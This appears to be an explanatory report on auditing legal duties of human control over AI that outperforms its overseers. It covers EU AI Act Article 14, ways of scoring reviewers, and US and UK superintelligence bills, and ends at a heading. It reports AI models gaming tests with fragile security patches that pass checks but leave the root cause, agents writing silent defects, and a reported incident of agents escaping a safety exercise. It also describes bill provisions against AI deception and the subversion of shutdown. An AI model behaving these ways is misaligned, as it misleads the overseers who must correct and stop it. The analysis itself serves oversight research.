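# Auditing a Legal Duty of Human Control When AI Outperforms Its Overseers

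## What a duty of human control demands and what an auditor can check

A duty of human control is a legal requirement that people can direct, judge, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union has enacted such a duty in Article 14 of its AI Act, and bills in the United States and the United Kingdom deal with AI beyond human control. The overseer is the person or team responsible for checking the system's work and intervening when something is wrong. An auditor is an independent party who checks whether the overseer can do that job. Aviation and nuclear power have had both roles for decades. AI makes oversight harder because the system may be much better at the task than the overseer. As this capability gap widens, it becomes more difficult to find out whether the overseer has any control.

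Suppose a company's program unpacks ZIP archives from customers. It should write files only into a folder named "uploads", so it checks that each file's path begins with that name. An attacker gets past the check by aiming a file at a neighbouring folder, "uploads-private", whose name begins the same way. (Apache Commons Compress, a Java library, had a bug of this kind.) A model that is better at security than anyone on the team writes a fix of about twenty lines. The tests pass, the fix blocks the attacker's archive, and the model's explanation reads well. One employee, who is the human in control under the law, must now approve or reject the fix.

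The employee can reject the patch but may not be able to tell whether it deserves rejection. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, gave two mid-2026 models six complex vulnerabilities to repair and found that the models often added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for software developers, quotes the team's warning that judging such a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities on which the best agent produced a correct fix in 59% of tasks, so a model can be more capable than its reviewer and still often be wrong. Patches also arrive in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that the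 latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

### Four meanings of control

"Human control" in a law can mean four things. The law can require that people be able to stop a system by halting it, refusing its output or undoing what it did. It can require that they be able to judge its outputs, which here means telling a sound fix from a faulty one. It can require that they understand what the system built. Or it can set a capability ceiling, which limits how capable a system may be, whatever controls surround it.

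*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) distinguishes the power to stop a harm from the knowledge needed to judge when and how to stop it. An overseer has "causal power" if some action of theirs can avert the risk, and "epistemic access" if they know that the risk is imminent and which action would help. The overseer must also be able and willing to carry out the action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on the same distinction when they divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. They warn that an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. For example, a security engineer may spot a bad fix but have no power to stop it because the company installs fixes automatically.

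Stopping an AI system takes little knowledge of its field. A receptionist could refuse the ZIP fix as effectively as a cryptographer could. An auditor who knows nothing about security can also test the power to stop by having someone give the order and checking whether the installation halts. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give a stop button as an example of what a compliance checklist might include. They worry that an organisation can tick every item on a checklist while its overseers catch nothing. They contrast checklists with watching overseers at work and counting what they detect, which takes far more resources.

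Some systems do not stop safely. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers automated industrial plants and flight decks, points out that an aircraft in the air needs stabilising rather than shutting down, and that stabilising it takes skill. Knowing when to press a stop button also takes judgment. The law presumably requires overseers to have that judgment as well as a working button.

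Judging an AI's work takes a great deal of knowledge, and a programming study provides direct evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. Every participant could intervene by editing the code or sending the agent back to work. They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. Self-described beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Results also varied widely by task, from 8% resolved on one to 75% on another. Still, success was associated with programming skill but not with experience using AI agents.

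One of those tasks also shows that judging work differs from understanding it. The agent had written code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone could catch this fault without reading the code, by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing a balance other than zero. An engineer who could explain the whole design might still approve one bad line late in the afternoon. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) therefore proposes examining understanding separately, in something like a thesis defence, where the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to auditors without AI help.

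A capability ceiling limits how capable a system can be but requires nothing of its overseer. A system well under the ceiling can run with no off switch and nobody watching, while one far above it may have an excellent off switch. A company could therefore comply fully with a capability ceiling and fail a duty of human control, or the reverse, so an auditor has to establish which duty the law imposes before testing anything.

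### The missing answer key

To score an overseer's judgement, the auditor needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of both the AI system and the overseer. Suppose the auditor pulls a hundred fixes that the employee approved. To count any faulty ones, the auditor has to identify them, and the auditor may be no better at security than the employee. Hiring a stronger expert works as long as one exists. An auditor who asks another AI model then needs to know whether that model's answers are correct. If the auditor and the employee agree about a fix, they may have made the same mistake.

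Bainbridge saw the problem in factories. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate for some decision, she argued, it is impossible for the human monitor to know which of the computer's decisions to accept.

Mierczuk and colleagues had better resources than most auditors will, yet their results are disputed. For every vulnerability they had the repair published by the software's own maintainers. Two models graded each patch, and people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. Wheeler reports that, by the team's count, the models being tested fully resolved the vulnerability without materially changing the software's behaviour 26.0% of the time. In a later review, critics objected that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden testing. They found that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067, leaving out cases where a model seemed to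 have used the published repair) blocked the attack supplied with the task, though they accepted that blocking one attack is not a full repair. An auditor who used these patches to grade a human reviewer would first have to choose whether to require a full repair or only a blocked attack, and the grade would depend heavily on that choice.

Some legal aims may have no correct answer to check against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. They argue that without concrete standards, a company could present virtually any arrangement as compliant and justify its choice afterwards.

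An auditor can check human oversight without outperforming the system. The auditor can plant errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did and as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans, and so know where the errors are. The auditor can also score some decisions later, once their outcomes are known, for example when an attacker breaks through an approved fix or a patient falls ill.

Researchers can also run experiments in which a weaker party, such as a non-expert or a smaller model, stands in for the human and judges a stronger system on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Much of the work on scalable oversight (methods that let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems) works this way. Finally, some outputs, especially mathematical proofs, come in a form that a simple program can check.

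Each of these substitutes a case with a known answer for the case the auditor cares about, and the substitution can fail. People plant the faults they can think of, which may not be the faults a very capable model makes. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) observes that scalable oversight research has rarely examined the biases that other fields have documented in people who work with machines. A small model standing in for the human may therefore err quite differently from a tired employee. A program also checks only what somebody wrote it to check, which is how some of the fixes passed the tests while leaving the root cause in place.

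### Scoring an overseer

An auditor who knows which outputs are faulty can calculate three rates. Suppose an AI writes 100 fixes, 10 faulty and 90 sound, and a careful reviewer flags 8 of the faulty ones and 9 of the sound ones. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. If this reviewer rejects everything they flag, the override rate is 17%.

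An auditor needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test that counts only hits rewards suspicion, and proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, reports a hit rate of 99% with a false-alarm rate of 58%. It also records whether the overseer named the actual fault, which helps avoid crediting lucky rejections.

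Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with picking out faint signals, combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the careful reviewer, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound fixes equally often scores zero, however many they flag. A rate of 0% or 100%, which is more likely in a test with few faults, makes z infinite, so statisticians usually add a half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults. Ten hits out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. They adjust the false-alarm rate in the same way.

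Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, so not every missed fault is an example of it. The careful reviewer missed two faults. Either miss could be automation bias if the reviewer's own test had failed and they approved the output anyway, but not if they had no sign of trouble. The difference is hard to tell in practice. In five cases in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran a check that exposed the defect but did not recognise what they were seeing, which could be deference to the machine or lack of skill.

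### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect because a company can calculate it from its own logs without knowing which outputs were faulty, but it proves very little for the same reason. The table compares the careful reviewer with three other invented cases, again with 100 fixes each.

| Case | Faulty fixes | Faulty ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Override rate | Hit rate | Faulty fixes approved |
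|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 10 | 8 | 9 | 17% | 80% | 2 |
| Careless reviewer | 10 | 2 | 15 | 17% | 20% | 8 |
| Excellent system, attentive reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Weaker system, inattentive reviewer | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |

An override rate of 1% fits an excellent system whose reviewer catches its only mistake. It fits equally well a system that is wrong one time in ten and a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The two cases at 17% show that a high rate is no more reassuring. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, then

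override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

and the auditor who sees only the left-hand side has one equation with three unknowns. Learning p would help a little, and there are ways to estimate it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for tasks beyond any single expert, in which specialists who can only rule answers out still provide enough information to estimate how often a system is right. But this leaves H and F undetermined, and those are the two figures that describe the overseer.

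People also override AI for reasons unrelated to faults. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked students and professionals to choose between pairs of patches, including the ZIP repair. Participants favoured patches that clearly explained how they fixed the vulnerability. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one patch in each pair, and some participants switched to that patch. All the patches were sound and written by AI, so the experiment cannot measure how well people detect errors. In a company's log, though, a reviewer who rejected a sound patch because of its label would look the same as one who had found a fault.

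*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) would have auditors collect rejection and correction rates, along with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend, their training and a reading of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the overseer agreed with the AI, and requiring overseers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Auditing agreements can reveal faults the overseer missed, since all of those are among the approvals. But somebody has to decide which approvals were wrong, and that again requires ground truth.

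Signs of effort are a poor substitute. The participants observed by Dissanayake and colleagues did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but they still left 43 defects unresolved. In 79% of those failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was more informative, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But if an employer rewarded long reviews, reviewers would presumably take longer whether or not they were thinking about the work.

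### The skill that supervision needs

A hit rate describes an overseer only at the time of the test, and the overseer may later lose skill or be replaced. The worry that automation erodes the skill needed to supervise it goes back to Bainbridge. She wrote that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching does not replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI. The employee in the ZIP case may recognise a bad path check from having written a few, but a successor who has only ever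 approved the model's fixes has had no such practice.

Managers who wanted operators to pay attention made them keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A rule that reviewers must give reasons for agreeing could fail in the same way, particularly now that a model can draft the reasons. Bainbridge preferred to have operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An auditor who tests a team of reviewers would therefore do well to ask how many fixes its members still write themselves, and to repeat the test when that number falls.

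## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duty of human control applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or identifying people remotely by their faces. Others are products, or safety parts of products, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices. The model that repaired the ZIP program would probably fall outside both lists, so a university that marks exams with AI is a better example. Suppose the exam is in graduate mathematics, a teaching assistant checks the marks, and the system can follow some proofs that the assistant cannot.

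The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, here the university, which uses it. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026) requires a design that lets "natural persons", meaning human beings, oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

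Article 14(4) lists five abilities and requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to exercise them. A provider could arguably satisfy that wording with a system that a competent assistant could oversee, even if the university then gave the job to someone who could not.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the university's own duties as a deployer. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. An auditor of the provider would therefore test the design on typical teaching assistants,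 while an auditor of the university would test the assistants it employs.

### The five abilities as tests

The table pairs each ability with something an auditor could watch for in the marking case.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What an auditor could observe | If the system is more skilled than the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The assistant predicts which kinds of answer the system marks badly, and notices when the auditor loads the wrong marking scheme | Loses force for subtle errors, holds for gross malfunctions |
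| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Assistants who see a wrong AI mark make no more mistakes than assistants who see no mark | Loses most of its force |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The assistant explains what a mark or a warning means, and the explanation matches the provider's instructions | Holds for scores, loses force for reasoning the overseer cannot follow |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A mark that the assistant changes reaches the student's record | The power holds, but knowing when to use it loses force |
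| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The assistant halts a batch midway and no half-marked results go out | The power holds, but knowing when to use it loses force |

Point (b) expressly names automation bias, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, but it covers only awareness of the tendency. An assistant could recite the definition and still accept every mark the AI gives. To test behaviour, the auditor could randomly split the assistants into two groups, give both the same exam answers and show only one group the AI's marks, some of them wrong. Suppose that, on the answers the AI marked wrongly, 30% of assistants err when they work alone and 55% err when they can see the AI's mark. The difference of 25 percentage points estimates how much seeing the wrong marks raised the error rate. Researchers have run similar trials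 with doctors reading scans.

A capability gap makes the result hard to act on, because deferring to a better marker is usually sensible. Let p again be the share of outputs that are faulty, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. If the assistant corrects every fault they flag, spoils every sound mark they flag, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, then checking does more good than harm only when

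F < pH / (1 − p)

An assistant who catches half of the system's wrong marks can still make the results worse overall by spoiling correct ones. If the system gets 10% of marks wrong, this happens when the assistant spoils more than about 5.6% of the correct marks. If it gets 2% wrong, the limit falls to about 1%. The more accurate the system becomes, the more accurate its overseer has to be to improve on it, and an auditor who trains assistants to resist the system could easily cause them to exceed this limit.

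The skill needed to interpret output depends on the kind of output. The provider's instructions define what a confidence figure of 90% means, so the auditor can mark the assistant's explanation right or wrong. If the system instead writes a paragraph on why a proof fails, the assistant has to follow the mathematics to interpret it, and interpreting is then much the same task as judging. Point (a) raises a related difficulty, because the auditor can check the assistant's predictions about the system's weak spots only against a record of the system's past errors, which somebody better than the assistant has to compile.

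Points (d) and (e) are the easiest to test, but an override that works in the software may still be unusable in practice. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An auditor can calculate the time per answer from the university's own figures, which is decent evidence on whether the deployer has given its overseers the support that Article 26 requires.

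Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. If a student appeals in the eighth month and a professor finds that the AI's mark was wrong, the record of what the assistant saw and did may already be gone. If the auditor plans to score decisions once their outcomes are known, the deployer would need to keep the logs for longer than six months.

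Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement can be lifted for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can do serious damage.

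The value of a second verifier depends on whether the two people check the match "separately". If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second verifier can see the first one's answer, or if both rely on the same confidence score, the figure could stay close to 20%. An auditor should therefore look at what was on the second verifier's screen, because two signatures in a log do not establish that two people checked the match separately.

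### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Neither article binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14. The reasons for the delay given in its recitals include late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

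A provider that sells the first unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. An exam-marking system that reaches private universities in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Switching to a much stronger model would presumably count as a significant change, but a provider that updates its model slightly every month might dispute when the changes became significant.

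The late standards matter because they will largely decide what providers have to show. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Under the Commission's draft request, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Training records and manuals will normally be enough if the standard on human oversight requires nothing more, but providers will have to measure detection rates if the standard requires them.

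CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the standards, have missed their deadlines, which a Council of the EU timeline lists as April 2025 and then August 2026. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that they adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026. The human oversight standard was still a draft. The German standards institute released the English version, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A draft carries no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and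 26, which could fill part of the gap.

### From checklists to experiments

Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with watching overseers at work, and expect compliance testing to develop somewhere between the two. Their sample checklist covers whether there is a stop button, whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI, and whether the overseer has had adequate training. All three items are close to the text of Article 14. Such a list is quick to complete and resembles the audits companies already undergo. But one could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a fresh check.

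Researchers who observe overseers at work can also compare oversight arrangements, for instance by testing which style of explanation helps overseers most. Such experiments give direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study may not be conclusive. Results may not carry over between settings, because watching an autonomous vehicle demands hours of vigilance while overseeing a hiring tool may call for ethical reasoning. The tests may also need repeating when the system is updated or the staff change.

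Estimating an assistant's hit rate precisely takes many planted errors. If an assistant catches 16 of 20, the estimated hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take roughly 250 errors. If one answer in ten contains an error, the assistant has to check 2,500 answers, which takes more than 80 hours at two minutes each. Pooling results from several assistants divides the work but can hide one who catches almost nothing.

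Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. Auditors could also divide the work according to the five abilities listed in Article 14. A checklist is largely enough for the power to override and the stop button, provided the auditor presses the button instead of just confirming that it exists. Understanding the system, interpreting its output and resisting automation bias depend on the overseers themselves, and for these abilities a checklist mostly records that someone attended a course.

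Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, is more pessimistic about testing. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but a regulator can observe only whether a deployer followed procedure by assigning someone and training them. Bauer concludes that a provider can certify the capability only by promising to pay if the work goes wrong. This seems too strong where an auditor can test against known answers. It is more persuasive where nobody has those answers, though even then the provider pays only if someone can later establish the failure.

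A non-binding guideline from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), proposes that systems have a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff catch them. In one of its examples, the software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and supply the right one. Requiring the correct dose is useful because a doctor who rejected proposals at random would rarely produce it.

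AESIA confines forced errors to test environments because they could cause real errors in live use. Airports, by contrast, plant false threats in live baggage scans, where missing one harms nobody. Under AESIA's restriction, doctors may know they are being tested and concentrate harder than usual.

The guideline's list of evidence is much closer to a checklist, with 32 documents that can help show compliance. Sixteen pair the deployer's requirements with the provider's manuals on subjects such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. Eight are manuals for the interface through which people monitor the system. The rest cover governance, the level of autonomy and the means of stopping the system. Only one item on the list concerns forced errors, and it is a manual describing the function, not a record of the results. A hospital could therefore file all 32 documents even if its doctors had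 missed every forced error. AESIA tells deployers to analyse how staff respond, so the results ought to exist. An auditor should ask for them, and for how often staff rejected sound proposals.

AESIA also recommends that in high-risk uses a person normally validate each action, even when there are many, and that the system record what it proposed and what the person finally did. An auditor can pick approved cases from those records to re-examine.

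### What counts as effective

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". In a framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harms from the system less likely and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two perform better together than either would alone.

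A university could hope for handover even with a system far better than its assistants, at least when the system crashes or reports that it cannot read a script. Error detection becomes harder to achieve as the gap between the system and the assistants widens. Synergy requires the assistant's false-alarm rate to stay below the limit calculated above, which is very low for a very accurate system.

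Harm is the right thing to care about, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a system left alone would cause one serious harm in every 10,000 decisions. An overseer who did nothing would have a 37% chance of seeing no serious harms after 10,000 decisions, and about a 5% chance after 30,000. Auditors of rare harms will therefore usually have to measure how well overseers detect errors instead, and assume that catching errors prevents harm.

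The framework does help somewhat with a capability gap, because it does not rely only on the person checking each output. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight from a systemic layer, where people study the system's aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain it, and from a compliance layer, where people enforce legal and contractual obligations. In their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions while a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. A university might likewise have two professors re-mark a random sample of scripts each term. They could find that the system marks down unusual proofs, a pattern that a teaching assistant checking one script at a time would not see. The professors must still be able to judge the proofs, but the university needs only two of them, and they can take as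 long as they like.

### Green's objection and the remedies

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), disputes the assumption that human overseers do much good. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the functions these policies give them. Green also argued that the policies protect faulty tools and those responsible for them. If a city wants to use a contested tool for spotting benefit fraud, for example, it can point to the official who reviews each case. The review makes the tool look acceptable without fixing its faults, and when a family wrongly loses its income, the vendor and the city can blame the official. On this argument, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because it gives people a false sense of security about a tool that the city would otherwise have had to defend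 on its merits.

Article 14 is less vulnerable to this objection than a bare requirement to keep a human involved. It mentions automation bias, and Article 26 requires overseers to have competence and authority. The Act also has separate rules on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those rules are applied. A provider cannot lawfully make up for an inaccurate system by adding a reviewer. But if an auditor accepts the reviewer's training certificate as proof of oversight, the objection applies almost unchanged. Gaube and colleagues also grant much of Green's first step, accepting that overseers miss errors, that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases, and that in some settings it may not be humanly possible.

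Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would place the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, and make it much harder to shift the blame onto a junior official.

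Proof before deployment fits the AI Act fairly well, since providers must already assess a system's conformity before putting it on the market. Article 14 does not explicitly require that assessment to include an experiment with overseers, though a harmonised standard could call for one. A provider cannot test people whom its customers have not yet hired, but it could show that typical users succeed under stated conditions, such as two minutes per answer and a certain level of mathematics. The deployer would then have to show that its own staff meet those conditions, and repeat the test when the model or the staff change. All of this costs money, and Langer and colleagues warn that small firms already lack the means to run a compliance department.

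The case is harder if the experiment is sound and shows that overseers add nothing because the system is so much better than they are. Under Green's scheme, the agency could no longer cite oversight as a safeguard and would have to justify the algorithm without it or stop using the algorithm. Article 14 requires effective oversight of every high-risk system, so on a strict reading a provider could not lawfully sell this one, even if it made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. A lenient reading, based on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", would allow the overseer's role to be reduced to watching for breakdowns and pressing the stop button.

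## US and UK bills on AI beyond human control

Article 14 puts no limit on how capable a high-risk system may be. Four proposals in the United States and the United Kingdom, none of them law, address systems so capable that people might lose control of them. Two would ban artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. The other two rely more on regulators, auditors and standards. The table lists each proposal's limits on capability separately from its duties of human control.

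| Proposal | Capability ceilings | Control duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Ban on superintelligence and on systems with "precursor" traits; pause on advanced AI | Removal of a system's ability to subvert shutdown commands | Introduced 23 September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban on systems that can neutralise the state; limits on four dangerous skills | In effect, a person must approve each material stage of AI research done by AI | Introduced September 2026, without government support |
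| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Ban on self-improving models until safeguards exist | Standards for human control and kill switches | Planned but not introduced as of 29 September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, if the regulator requires them | Specified levels of human oversight; emergency power to stop a model | Discussion draft as of 4 December 2026 |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

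A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. In their early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition based on performance covered systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The introduced bill seems to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

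An auditor could test "most" by listing tasks and counting those on which the system beats people, but the result would depend on which tasks are listed and which people are used for comparison. Suppose a system outperforms a typical adult on 90 tasks out of 100, a professional in the relevant field on 60, and the world's best expert on 20. It is illegal by the first two comparisons and legal by the third. The list is also open to dispute, because mathematics could count as one task or as thirty. Unless the law or a regulator specifies the tasks and the comparison group, two competent auditors could test the same model and disagree about whether it is legal.

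The early summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. An auditor would therefore have to test the model both as supplied and with extra training and better tools. Finding such a modification would show that the system was covered, but an auditor who found none might have missed one.

The other definition covers a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can test that ability directly, but an auditor could test component skills in a simulation, such as breaking into networks or deceiving officials. A model might have all of these skills and still be unable to combine them, and a low score might only mean that the auditor set the test up badly.

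The pause on advanced AI is much easier to measure. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. An auditor can estimate operations from hardware records. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The operation count is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

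The strongest criticism concerns the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others listed in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception trait might cover a chatbot that convinces one person of something false.

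Reason argues that the research trait already covers leading models. It cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill sets no such threshold for "automate", and its sponsors claimed in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

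A court is not bound by a press release and could read "automate" as requiring a system to perform the whole research process. But an auditor could not tell from the bill's wording whether a model that designs half of a company's experiments is legal. The sponsors would presumably reply that they intend to stop some current work. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Under the early summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow a developer to make an existing model comply.

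Sanders defends the ban by arguing that it would be irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced systems when they admit they are losing control. The announcement also cited an incident that Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaping a safety exercise and hacking another company. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

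Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the bill's full text was out, Marcus (2026) accepts that the United States needs an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for "a more measured approach". Critics often object that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements.

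Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. This makes the vague definitions more serious, because a researcher could be prosecuted over a threshold nobody has set. The bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once without defining it, so the shorter bill would need its own definition.

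### The UK bill

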